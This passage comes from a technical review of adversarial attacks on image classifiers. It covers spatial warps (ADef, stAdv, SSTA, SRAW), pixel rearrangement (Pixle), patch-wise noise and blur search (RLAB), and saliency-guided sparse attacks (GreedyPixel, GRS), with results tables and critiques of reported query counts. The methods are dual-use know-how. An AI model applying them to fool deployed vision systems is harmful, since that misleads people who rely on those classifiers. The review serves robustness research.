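Suppose only two pixels matter, both can move only sideways, and f(x) = −0.53. The first has a classifier gradient of 2 and is on an edge where the image rises by 0.8 per pixel, so D = 1.6. The second has a gradient of 6 but is in a smooth area with a slope of 0.05, so D = 0.3. The formula moves them by 0.32 and 0.06 of a pixel, and the predicted gain is 1.6 × 0.32 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.53. The attack moves the first pixel about five times as far as the second, even though the classifier is three times as sensitive to the second.

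ADef then smooths the field with a Gaussian filter and rescales it so that it still satisfies the equation. It warps the image with this field and queries the classifier. If the label is still correct, it repeats the calculation from the warped image. It can compute fields for several wrong classes at each step and use the field that moves pixels least.

Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the label without moving any pixel by more than three pixels.

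| Network | Success | Average largest shift | Average ℓ∞ size | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network A | 99.85% | 1.20 pixels | 0.75 | 7.0 |
| MNIST, network B | 99.51% | 1.08 pixels | 0.77 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 99.78% | 0.56 pixels | 0.19 | 4.2 |

On Inception-v3, the largest distance any pixel moved was little more than half a pixel on average, but the largest change in pixel value was about 52 brightness levels. Attacks on ImageNet classifiers at the time commonly limited this change to 2 levels.

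ADef works less well when the warp has to be smooth. Without smoothing, it succeeded on 99.12% of images for Inception-v3. With a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 8 pixels, the rate fell to 67.54%, and the average largest shift rose from 0.53 to 1.17 pixels. An unsmoothed warp can move each pixel independently by a fraction of a pixel, which in effect recolours it within the range of its neighbours' values. Part of ADef's success may therefore come from recolouring pixels rather than bending shapes. Alaifari and colleagues add that the three-pixel limit may be too strict for smooth warps, which can move pixels further without making the image look odd.

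ADef's linear approximation is also flawed because bilinear sampling has a kink at zero displacement. Suppose the pixel with value 0.2 has a left-hand neighbour of 0.5 and a right-hand neighbour of 0.9. Reading 0.3 of a pixel to the right raises its value by 0.21, and reading 0.3 to the left raises it by 0.09. But a single slope predicts a rise in one direction and an equal fall in the other. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, show that this error shrinks only in proportion to the shift, although the errors of different pixels can cancel out in the margin. They studied rotations and translations of whole images, but ADef linearises at the same kink. ADef can partly compensate because it checks the label and recomputes the field after every step.

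### Pixle: rearranging the pixels an image already has

Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini (2022), in *Pixle*, describe a score-based attack that copies pixels from one place in the image to another. It works as follows:

1. Pick a small patch at a random position.
2. Choose a destination elsewhere in the image for each pixel in the patch, and overwrite what is there.
3. Query the classifier and record the true class's probability.
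4. Try up to 50 such patches, keep the change that lowers the probability most, and start again from the new image.

The attack stops when the label changes or after about 100 rounds. The results below are for random destinations.

| Images and network | Side of the patch | Success | Average queries | Average pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 1 | 100% | 314 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 3 | 100% | 119 | 26.8 |
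| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1 | 94.5% | 1,417 | 28.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3 | 98.0% | 341 | 155.7 |

Larger patches require fewer queries but change more pixels. Pomponi and colleagues compared Pixle with the one-pixel attack, limited to five pixels, and with an attack that draws coloured curves over the image. They didn't test it against Sparse-RS, which also searches at random but can use any extreme colour.

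Pixle is geometric in the sense that it takes every new pixel value from elsewhere in the image. A displacement field can therefore describe the result exactly. If the pixel at (10, 10) receives a copy of the one at (60, 40), its displacement is (50, 30), and pixels the attack leaves alone have zero displacement. A variant that swaps the two pixels instead of copying one over the other keeps the image's collection of colours exactly the same.

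But Pixle doesn't bend the image, because it doesn't move neighbouring pixels together. In the example, stAdv's penalty would be about 58 for each neighbour that stayed put. A viewer would see a stray dot, as in any other few-pixel attack, and the ℓ0 size describes the change well. Pomponi and colleagues present Pixle as an ℓ0 attack. In practice, it is a pixel search that can use only the colours already in the image.

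### Are these attacks local or guided by saliency?

Pixle, stAdv and ADef do not use a saliency map to choose a region. Pixle's source patch is small, but choosing destinations at random can scatter the copies across the whole image. stAdv and ADef both optimise a displacement field over every pixel. Their fields often end up concentrated in one area, but neither method requires this.

In one ImageNet photograph, Xiao and colleagues found that nearly 90% of stAdv's displacements fell on a mountain bike, although the picture contained other objects. ADef's formula explains why this can happen. It gives large displacements where the classifier is sensitive and the image has strong contrast, and a bicycle has many sharp edges. The concentration doesn't prove that the classifier relies mainly on the bicycle, because warping a smooth background barely changes the image.

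Other attacks confine the warp to part of the image. Deng and Zeng (2019) proposed an early one in *Generate adversarial examples by spatially perturbing on the meaningful area*. SSTA, the attack from the study with the longer viewing time, starts with the pixels that a salient object detector scores highest. If the attack fails after a set number of steps, it lowers the score threshold to enlarge the region. It also limits the size of the displacement field directly instead of penalising roughness.

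SSTA succeeded on at least 99.86% of images for five ImageNet classifiers, compared with 100% for stAdv. Its average LPIPS score, which measures visible difference using a neural network's internal features, was 0.004, versus 0.160 for stAdv. Participants judged 89% of its images to be unmodified. However, SSTA differs from stAdv in both the region and the limit on the field, and the paper doesn't test the same limit on the whole image or on a random region. The success rate also doesn't show how often the first, most salient region was enough, because the region can grow.

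*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse for radar images of military vehicles. It moves nine control points on a 3-by-3 grid and bends the image smoothly between them. The central point, which covers the vehicle, can move only a little, while the eight around it can move farther. Grad-CAM had shown that the classifiers responded more to the background than to the vehicle, so a map of the object and a map of the classifier's response would have highlighted different regions.

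Averaged across eight classifiers, SRAW caused misclassification on 78.62% of images, compared with 72.95% for PGD. The gap was wider on an adversarially trained ResNet, at 62.95% against 48.33%. These results support attacking the regions the classifier uses rather than those a person would look at. However, the advantage may not carry over to photographs, because radar backgrounds are unusually plain.

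Another recent attack, *When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), wrinkles the whole image rather than one region. It generates the wrinkles from waves with random centres and adds mild shading to match. A genetic algorithm adjusts the wrinkles' strength and frequency using only the classifier's scores. The attack targets models that match images with text, and the altered images also mislead models that write captions and answer questions about pictures.

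### How well current models withstand warps

Training against changes in pixel values still gives little protection against stAdv. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ2 attacks had 69.7% accuracy under those attacks but only 2.08% under stAdv. Adding a penalty on how far an ℓ2 attack could move the logits raised accuracy under stAdv to 48.23%, even though the model had never trained on warped images. Fine-tuning the original model on stAdv images alone raised accuracy under stAdv to 54.5% but lowered it under ℓ2 attacks to 45.45%.

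Combining a warp with faint noise makes a stronger attack than either alone. Jordan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on such combined attacks, but its accuracy against them was still only 9.74%. Noise alone, of up to 8 brightness levels, left the same network with 36.09% accuracy. Adding shifts of up to 0.4 of a pixel reduced this to 22.81% and lowered the average LPIPS score by 7%, so the stronger attack was less visible by that measure.

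Mathematical guarantees cover only very small free-form warps. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) gave the first proofs of robustness to displacement fields. *DeformRS* (2021) certified 60% of CIFAR-10 images against fields with an ℓ2 size of up to 2 pixels. Moving every pixel of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image by 2 pixels gives a field of size 2 × √1,024 = 64, far beyond that guarantee.

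Newer verification work mostly deals with transformations of the whole image, which take only a few numbers to describe. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers changes of camera angle. Its method could verify robustness to an upward or downward tilt of up to 5° for only 5% of MNIST cases and 10% of CIFAR-10 cases. Neither method covers a warp that bends one object and leaves the rest of the picture in place.

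## Noise, blur, brightness and dead pixels applied patch by patch

Even without an attacker, camera images can contain sensor noise, lens blur, underexposure and dead pixels. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) describes RLAB, a score-based attack that applies such distortions to small square patches until the classifier errs. The attacker supplies a filter, such as noise or blur, and RLAB searches for the patches where it most disrupts classification.

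### One step of the attack

RLAB normally uses patches of 2 by 2 pixels. For the noise filter, it prepares several noise patterns in advance, drawing each value from a normal distribution with a variance of 0.005 (pixel values run from 0 to 1). Each step then runs as follows:

1. Pick one pattern, try it on every patch in turn and record how far the true class's probability falls.
2. Try restoring patches that earlier steps distorted, and record how the probability responds.
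3. Rank the patches in two lists, one for adding distortion and one for removing it, by the change in probability per unit of ℓ2 size.
4. Distort the patches at the top of the first list and restore those at the top of the second, where restoring costs the attack least.
5. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise return to step 1.

A learned policy decides only how many patches to distort and how many to restore. In *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 version by the same group, the policy picks one number N, up to 8, and RLAB distorts N + 1 patches and restores N. The 2025 version chooses the two numbers separately but always restores fewer patches than it distorts.

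The policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means that it learns from rewards by trial and error. Its input, called the state, consists of the two ranked lists, the class probabilities and the ℓ2 size of the change over the last four steps. The reward for a step is

reward = ΔD / Δ‖r‖₂

D = −1/log(1/p_y) + Σ_k 1/log(1/p_k)

Here p_y is the true class's probability, the sum covers the highest-scoring other classes, and Δ‖r‖₂ is the ℓ2 size that the step added. D rises as probability moves from the true class to the others. Suppose the true class is cat, and a step changes the probabilities of cat, dog and lorry from 67%, 30% and 3% to 55%, 41% and 4%. With natural logarithms, D rises from −1.38 to −0.24. If the step added 0.1 to the ℓ2 size, the reward is 11.4.

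This formula gives very uneven rewards. A fall in p_y from 99% to 98% raises D by about 50 through the first term alone, whereas a fall from 50% to 40% raises it by 0.35. The largest rewards therefore come from the first small falls on images the classifier is sure about. The formula also assumes that every step increases the total distortion. If a step removed more distortion than it added, the denominator would be negative, and a helpful step would be penalized.

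Once the label is wrong, RLAB reduces the distortion by restoring patches one at a time while keeping the label wrong. It starts with the patches that reduce the distortion's ℓ2 size the most for the least change in D. GreedyFool's second stage is also meant to reduce the distortion.

Sarkar and colleagues compare adding and removing distortions to a deep tree search, in which a chess program looks several moves ahead. Restoring patches lets RLAB correct earlier mistakes, but unlike a real look-ahead, it tests one patch at a time and can miss useful combinations of patches.

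The learned policy helps moderately. *Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, another 2023 version, replaced it with a fixed, tuned number of patches. The mean number of steps rose from 169 to 210, and the mean ℓ2 size rose from 4.03 to 5.62. Even the fixed rule used the patch rankings, so the attack's effectiveness probably comes mostly from the measurements in steps 1 and 2.

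### Why selected noise does more than random noise

Noise has no preferred direction, so adding it to a patch should raise the margin about as often as it lowers it. RLAB handles this by trying the noise on every patch and keeping it only where it lowers the margin.

Suppose the classifier is linear and noise on one patch changes the margin by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. Noise on 100 randomly chosen patches then typically raises or lowers the margin by about 0.1. Noise on the 100 most damaging of the 12,544 patches in a 224-by-224-pixel image lowers it by about 2.7, so selecting the patches makes the effect of equally strong noise about 27 times as large.

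A hundred patches is a realistic number. Sarkar and colleagues report a mean ℓ2 size of 2.48. Noise with a variance of 0.005 on one patch has an ℓ2 size of about 0.24, so their mean corresponds to about 100 patches, or 0.8% of the image.

### Results on ImageNet

Sarkar and colleagues used RLAB to attack a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. With Gaussian noise, it succeeded on every image, using a mean of 178 counted queries. The three other filters they tested also succeeded on every image.

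| Filter | Setting | Counted queries | Mean ℓ2 size | Largest ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Variance 0.005 | 166 | 2.48 | 4.74 |
| Brightness | Darken by 0.1 | 266 | 3.93 | 6.94 |
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation 1 | 201 | 5.33 | 9.30 |
| Dead pixels | Half the pixels in a patch | 75 | 13.58 | 21.16 |

Noise needed the smallest change and dead pixels needed the fewest steps, but this comparison depends on how strong each filter is. On a mid-grey patch, switching off half the pixels makes a change with an ℓ2 size of 1.2, about five times that of the noise, so fewer steps should be enough. Darkening by 0.5 instead of 0.1 cut the number of steps from 266 to 82. The results therefore don't show that classifiers are more sensitive to one kind of fault than to another of equal size.

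RLAB can also mix filters by choosing one at each step. In this setting, Sarkar and colleagues adjust the filters so each adds the same amount of distortion.

Larger patches give the attack less control over where the distortion goes.

| Side of patch | Patches in the image | Counted queries | Mean ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12,544 | 178 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 3,136 | 197 | 11.29 |
| 8 | 784 | 188 | 17.52 |
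| 16 | 196 | 133 | 32.16 |
| 32 | 49 | 114 | 63.45 |

Adding the noise once to every pixel would produce a change with an ℓ2 size of about 27. The change RLAB made has a size of 63.45, so RLAB must have distorted many patches repeatedly, and the attack can no longer usefully be called local.

Some of these figures conflict. The count for Gaussian noise is 178 in the main results and the patch-size test but 166 in the filter comparison. For darkening by 0.1, 6.94 is reported as the largest ℓ2 size in the filter comparison but as the average in a test of filter settings.

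The 2025 figure of 2.48 for 2-by-2 patches is even less certain, because the 2023 patch-size test gives 4.03. The other four rows are identical in both years, so the 2025 table seems to combine results from two versions of the attack. With the 2023 figure, moving from 2-by-2 to 4-by-4 patches makes the change 2.8 times as large instead of 4.6 times.

### What the query count leaves out

The figure of 178 is the number of steps. RLAB's pseudocode adds one to its counter per step, and the limit of 3,500 "queries" applies to that counter. But each step needs a separate probability for each of the 12,544 patches, and a classifier returns only one set of probabilities per image. Getting these probabilities therefore takes 12,544 evaluations per step, or about 2.2 million over 178 steps. Testing removals and cleaning up the image take additional evaluations.

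Sarkar and colleagues call the sweep a fully parallel, one-shot operation that takes a few cycles on a graphics processor. A processor can apply the filter to all the patches at once and classify many altered copies together. This saves time, but the classifier still has to process every copy. Score-based attackers often send their images to someone else's model, and its owner may charge for each image or limit the number of submissions.

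*Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* describes trying a noise pattern on all patches at every step, but its pseudocode places this sweep before the loop. That could mean RLAB measures the patches only once per image. The total would then be about 12,700 evaluations, still above the limit of 10,000 queries set for the rival attacks.

The comparison with Square Attack has a second problem. Sarkar and colleagues list Square Attack at 401 queries with an ℓ2 limit of 5, but *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) gives the same figure for an ℓ2 limit of 16.37. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) tested a limit of 5 on a ResNet-50. Their attack needed a mean of 616 queries and a median of 170, and failed on 0.7% of images.

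Correcting the limit makes Square Attack look worse, but has far less effect than correcting the unit. Square Attack evaluates the model once per iteration, so RLAB used about 3,600 times as many evaluations on average, or 21 times as many if it swept only once. The claim that RLAB needs the fewest queries is therefore false. RLAB does produce smaller changes, with a mean ℓ2 size of 2.48 or 4.03, whereas Square Attack uses nearly its whole allowance of 5. Someone testing their own model may find the extra evaluations worthwhile.

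The same correction applies to the patch-size test. As the patches grow, the counted queries fall only from 178 to 114, but the evaluations for the sweeps fall from 2.2 million to about 5,600. Small patches reduce the distortion but require far more computation. On CIFAR-10, where an image has only 256 patches, RLAB's mean of 60 counted queries means about 15,000 evaluations.

### Retraining on the attacked images

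Sarkar and colleagues also retrained classifiers for five epochs on images that RLAB had altered. On CIFAR-10, they compared this with retraining on images from Square Attack and from SimBA, a score-based attack that tries changes in random directions. The table gives a ResNet-50's error rate on 1,000 attacked images.

| Attack in the test | Retrained on SimBA | Retrained on Square Attack | Retrained on RLAB |
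|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | Not given | 99.80% | 7.81% |
| Square Attack | 55.83% | Not given | 51.61% |
| RLAB | 88.60% | 97.80% | Not given |

Retraining on RLAB images protected the classifier against SimBA far better than retraining on Square Attack images did. Against Square Attack, retraining on RLAB images was only about four percentage points better than retraining on SimBA images, and the classifier still mislabelled half the test images. The table doesn't give the classifier's error rates before retraining, so we can't tell how much any of the three methods improved it.

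The second test used CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 common kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather, at five strengths each. After retraining on RLAB images, the error rate averaged over three networks was 8.8 percentage points higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. The gap was 13.1 points for AugMix, a training method that blends several randomly altered copies of each image, and over 27 points for two other ways of mixing training images.

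This comparison is not reliable evidence that searched faults prepare a classifier for ordinary ones. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, report a total error of 12.7% on CIFAR-10-C for a DenseNet trained with their method. Sarkar and colleagues report a 15-point rise in error for AugMix on a DenseNet. A rise can't exceed the total error, though different training could explain the discrepancy. For CutMix, one of the other two methods, both papers give 33.5 for a DenseNet, but *AugMix* reports it as the total error and Sarkar and colleagues report it as the rise. Their figures for the rival methods may therefore include errors on clean images that their figures for RLAB exclude.

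RLAB also had an advantage because its default filter, Gaussian noise, is one of the 15 faults in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues kept all 15 out of AugMix's training because networks tend to memorise the corruptions they train on and then fail on new ones. Retraining on noisy patches may well help against sensor noise, but Sarkar and colleagues report only the average across faults, so we can't tell whether it helps against fog or motion blur. They also give no figure for the same classifiers before retraining.

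### Searched faults and random faults

Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness*. They used the same kind of search to build corrupted test sets and compared them with CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, whose corruptions were not aimed at a particular classifier. The search distorted images until a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and stronger versions multiplied the resulting distortion by up to five. The group then tested other classifiers on the images. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet.

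| Classifier | Random noise | Searched noise | Random blur | Searched blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, the search's target | 36.6% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 trained with AugMix | 50.8% | 32.8% | 51.6% | 36.5% |
| DeiT-B, a transformer trained to resist corruption | 89.0% | 81.7% | 57.4% | 59.7% |

The zeros arise because the search kept only images that the target mislabelled. The results for the other classifiers are more informative. Searched noise usually damaged their accuracy more than random noise did, even though it was smaller, with a mean ℓ2 size of 58.8 against 99.3 at the highest strength. Some of the weaknesses the search found were therefore common to several models.

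Sarkar and colleagues write that their images lowered accuracy more than random distortions did for all the robust models, but DeiT-B was slightly more accurate on searched blur than on random blur. On CIFAR-10, noise found by searching with a VGG-16 did not transfer to the robust classifiers. The blur comparison also used two different filters, because ImageNet-C has no Gaussian blur and the group used its defocus blur instead. A cleaner control would apply the same filter to the same number of randomly chosen patches.

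The two kinds of test answer different questions. A search asks whether any permitted fault r causes an error:

is there an r in the permitted set with m(x + r) < 0?

Random testing estimates how often faults leave the label correct:

P( m(x + r) > 0 ), with r drawn at random from the expected faults

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) draws this distinction, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the second goal as robustness to most changes rather than all.

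Searching for a patch that changes the label and picking a patch at random can give very different results for the same image. Suppose noise on exactly one of the 12,544 patches changes the label. A thorough search finds that patch, so the image counts as a failure, but a camera fault that hits one patch at random leaves the label unchanged 99.99% of the time.

Whether to test a model by searching for faults or by applying them at random depends on where the faults will come from. If an attacker can choose them, searching is the relevant test, and the size of the smallest successful change is more useful than a success rate of 100%. If they come from ordinary equipment, random testing gives an error rate that the tester can plan around. For example, 1,000 independent trials without an error indicate, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below about 0.3%. Searching can still find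 rare failures for an engineer to examine, but it can't measure how rare they are.

RLAB's filters resemble camera faults, but their placement is unrealistic. Sensor noise usually covers the whole frame, not just the 100 most damaging patches. Random tests also need realistic placement. A dead pixel stays in the same position in every photograph a camera takes, so a tester should use the same position for every image rather than draw a new one each time.

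## Whether saliency guidance makes attacks stronger

Sparse-RS chooses pixels at random, yet in the ImageNet tests described earlier it beat attacks that follow the gradient. For those classifiers, at least, something must be wrong with the usual case for saliency guidance, which runs as follows:

1. The gradient ranks pixels by how much a tiny change to each would lower the margin.
2. The ranking stays correct when the attack changes a pixel across its full range.
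3. The ranking also stays correct after the attack has changed other pixels.
4. An attack that takes the top pixels therefore needs the fewest changes.

The claim about tiny changes is true by definition if the attacker uses the gradient of the margin rather than of a single logit, but whether the rest holds depends on the classifier.

### From a tiny change to a full one

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe an MNIST digit classifier whose gradient is accurate for tiny changes but doesn't predict the effect of large ones. They had trained it to resist changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel. Its first layer had learned threshold units that output zero until a pixel's value passes 0.3, after which the output rises with the value. A black pixel has a value of 0, so its gradient through such a unit is zero, even though turning the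 pixel white would activate the unit. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so a gradient map is blank where a few large changes could alter the label.

The error bound of λC/2 described earlier, from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, covers less extreme cases. Suppose an attack changes one pixel by v, which lists the change in each channel, and g is the margin's gradient at that pixel. The prediction g·v assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way. If the gradient can vary by at most λ per unit of change, then after a fraction t of the change it differs from g by at most λt‖v‖. Adding up these differences gives

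|Δm − g·v| ≤ ∫₀¹ λt‖v‖² dt = λ‖v‖²/2 ≤ λC/2

where Δm is the true change in the margin. The last step holds because none of the C channels can change by more than 1.

For a colour pixel, the gradient's prediction of the change in margin is off by at most 1.5λ. If it predicts a fall of 0.4 and λ is 0.2, the margin must fall by at least 0.1. If λ is 0.5, the margin could fall by as much as 1.15 or rise by as much as 0.35. A steep gradient therefore doesn't guarantee that the margin will fall unless the predicted fall is more than 1.5λ.

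The bound is better for explaining errors than for predicting them, because the paper doesn't estimate λ and the gradient can jump in a ReLU network. The paper measures the errors directly by running a pixel search on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet models and pausing it before steps 100 and 1,000. At each pause, it tests the effect of adding each unused pixel to the set, one at a time, in the colour indicated by the gradient, and of removing each pixel already in the set. The table gives the correlations between the predicted and actual effects before step 1,000. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and a negative value means the prediction is misleading.

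| Models | Size of the effect of adding a pixel | Ranking of pixels to add | Ranking of pixels to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 model | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 models | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| Two CIFAR-10 models trained on Sparse-PGD attacks | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| Ordinary ImageNet model | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 |
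| Four robust ImageNet models | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

The ranking of pixels to add to the perturbation is weak even where it helps. On the robust ImageNet models, the ranking of pixels to remove from it is much better. The error bound doesn't explain this difference, because undoing a change is as large a step as making one and the bound is therefore the same for both.

A greedy attack uses only the highest-ranked pixels, and on two of the robust ImageNet models, adding one of these pixels raised the margin on average instead of lowering it. For the top 0.1% of unused pixels, about 50 per image, the gradient predicted that adding one would lower the margin by 0.074 on the first model and 0.079 on the second, but the margin rose by 0.020 and 0.053. The pixels with the largest gradients were also the ones where the margin was least linear.

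On two robust CIFAR-10 models, the top 0.1% is a single pixel per image. Adding it helped, lowering the margin by 0.072 and 0.110, but the predicted reductions were 0.461 and 0.564.

These measurements probably understate how useful the gradient is early in an attack. They cover only images that were still correctly classified after almost 1,000 steps, when the search had already found many of the useful pixels. Before step 100, on the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, gradient-guided swaps lowered the margin 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as the random swaps of Sparse-RS. Before step 1,000, the range was 2.1 to 4.6. The paper has no measurements at the unaltered image, where JSMA and GreedyFool make their first choices.

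### After other pixels have changed

Two changes made together interact very little. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the true effect of swapping one pixel for another with the sum of the separate effects of adding one and removing the other. The correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00 on all 17 models. This doesn't show that rankings stay accurate throughout an attack, because fifty changed pixels form 1,225 pairs, and many small interactions can add up.

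*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) measured interactions within complete attacks that were limited by ℓ2 size. It treated each block of 4 by 4 pixels as one unit and used the interactions between blocks to divide the attack into groups. This partly explains why blocks interacted more strongly within a group than across groups. The groups didn't always match objects. In a photograph of a girl, one group covered her neck, her hair and other areas with no obvious meaning. A map that scores each pixel separately can't represent such groups.

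A test of GreedyPixel gives more direct evidence that rankings become outdated. The standard version never updates its map, but Wang and colleagues also tested variants that work through only the first part of the ranking and then start again from the top. One variant reused the original map each time, and another recomputed it. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, where each colour value could change by up to 4/255.

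| Pixels tried before starting again | Target's gradients, original map | Target's gradients, new map | Substitute's gradients, original map | Substitute's gradients, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 50.3% | 97.4% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
| About 300 | 90.3% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 91.6% |
| About 500 | 98.6% | 100% | 97.6% | 98.8% |

Recomputing the saliency map helped in every row, most when the attack used only the top 100 pixels and the target's own gradients. Part of the gain may come from new maps including pixels that the old ones left out. The standard version, which goes through all 1,024 pixels before repeating any, succeeded every time with either source of gradients, so covering more of the image worked at least as well as updating the ranking.

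### Taking only the top pixels

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a comparison that is close to a direct test of whether saliency guidance makes attacks stronger. GreedyPixel had access to the target's own gradients but could change only the k pixels with the steepest gradients at the clean image. With a budget of five pixels, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's robust accuracy was 61.1% under GreedyPixel and 5.7% under sparse-AutoAttack. With ten pixels, the figures were 36.8% and 0.1%.

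So for at least 36.7% of the images, changing some set of ten pixels could change the label, but GreedyPixel failed with its ten top-ranked pixels. Those ten might still have worked, since GreedyPixel sets their colours one at a time and may have missed a good combination. Its ranking also ignores how far each pixel value can still move. The test is therefore stronger evidence against ranking pixels by the plain gradient map than against rankings in general.

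### Gradient-guided Random Search

The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient only to suggest changes. It starts with k random pixels in random colours, then repeats these steps:

1. Score every unused pixel by its predicted gain, using the formula given earlier that multiplies the gradient by the room left. Score every pixel in the set by −g·v, the amount by which its current change v should be lowering the margin.
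2. Draw q unused pixels to add, with a mild preference for high gains.
3. Draw q pixels to remove, with a stronger preference for low contributions.
4. Set each new pixel to the extreme colour that the signs of its gradient recommend.
5. Query the classifier. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
6. After a failed swap, don't propose the same pixels again until another swap succeeds or too few pixels remain.

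At first q is 80% of k, and it halves on a fixed schedule. The attack stops as soon as the label is wrong.

**The loss decides what to keep.** The earlier example of blind search, in which a set of 20 pixels must include 10 of the 50 equally helpful ones among 1,024, shows why this matters. If the attack accepts every candidate, each set succeeds with a probability of at most

C(20, 10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 184,756 × 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

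where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 pixels from 20. This is about one success in 70 million steps.

Now let the attack swap one random pixel at a time and keep only the swaps that lower the margin. If the set already has j helpful pixels, a swap succeeds when it removes an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one, which has the probability

p_j = (20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004

The first helpful pixel takes 1/p₀ ≈ 20 steps to find on average, and the tenth takes 1/p₉ ≈ 45. Finding all ten takes about 300 steps. Neither search uses guidance to choose its proposals, but the second keeps the helpful pixels it has already found.

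**GRS follows the gradient only loosely when it chooses new pixels.** It first rescales the predicted gains to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then draws a pixel with rescaled score z with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where a lower temperature T makes the draw follow the ranking more closely. GRS uses T = 4 when adding pixels. At that temperature, a pixel with z = 4 is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one, compared with 55 times as likely at T = 1.

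A high temperature limits the damage from a misleading ranking. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the swaps that would help score 0.5 below average. The paper's lower bound on how often guided proposals succeed, relative to random ones, is then

exp( −0.5/T − 1/(2T²) )

This is 86% at T = 4 but 37% at T = 1. Scores on robust ImageNet models have many more extreme values than a normal distribution, which narrows the choice of pixels further. On three of these models, even T = 2 effectively limits the choice to about two of the 50,126 unused pixels.

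GRS follows the gradient more closely when choosing pixels to remove, using T = 1 because the ranking is often more reliable for removals. On the four robust ImageNet models, removing a pixel chosen this way lost 35% to 37% less margin than removing a random one. At T = 4, it lost only 13% to 14% less.

**The gradient's signs set the colour.** Choosing a colour takes only three signs, while choosing a place requires comparing thousands of uncertain predictions. The colour given by these signs was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 models and 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance. GRS doesn't adjust a pixel's colour after adding the pixel, because in the paper's tests such adjustments only took up steps that could have gone to swaps.

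After rejecting a swap at a pixel, the attack waits before trying that pixel again. The gradient stays the same until the attack accepts a swap, so without this rule the search would keep selecting the same few high-scoring pixels.

### Results against other attacks

The table below shows robust accuracy in seven of the 18 main tests. Lower figures mean stronger attacks. Each attack ran for up to 10,000 steps or queries.

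| Model | Pixels | sAA | GRS | σ-zero | PGD₀ | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained ResNet | 20 | 6.3% | 4.6% | 23.3% | 23.7% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained ResNet | 20 | 4.7% | 6.4% | 26.9% | 15.1% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Sparse-PGD | 20 | 61.3% | 58.0% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 50 | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 48.2% | 42.2% |
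| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 50 | 7.6% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | 50 | 28.4% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 55.1% | 58.6% |

GRS was significantly stronger than the three-attack ensemble in eight of the 18 tests and weaker in one, on the ℓ2-trained ResNet in the table. The other nine tests showed no significant difference. GRS was also weaker on the ordinary ImageNet model when 100 pixels could change, leaving 0.9% of images correctly classified, compared with 0.3% for the ensemble.

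PGD₀ and GreedyPixel were far behind GRS on every robust model. σ-zero was statistically level with GRS on two ImageNet models and weaker on the other three. The fixed pixel budget puts σ-zero at a disadvantage, because it isn't designed to change a particular number of pixels.

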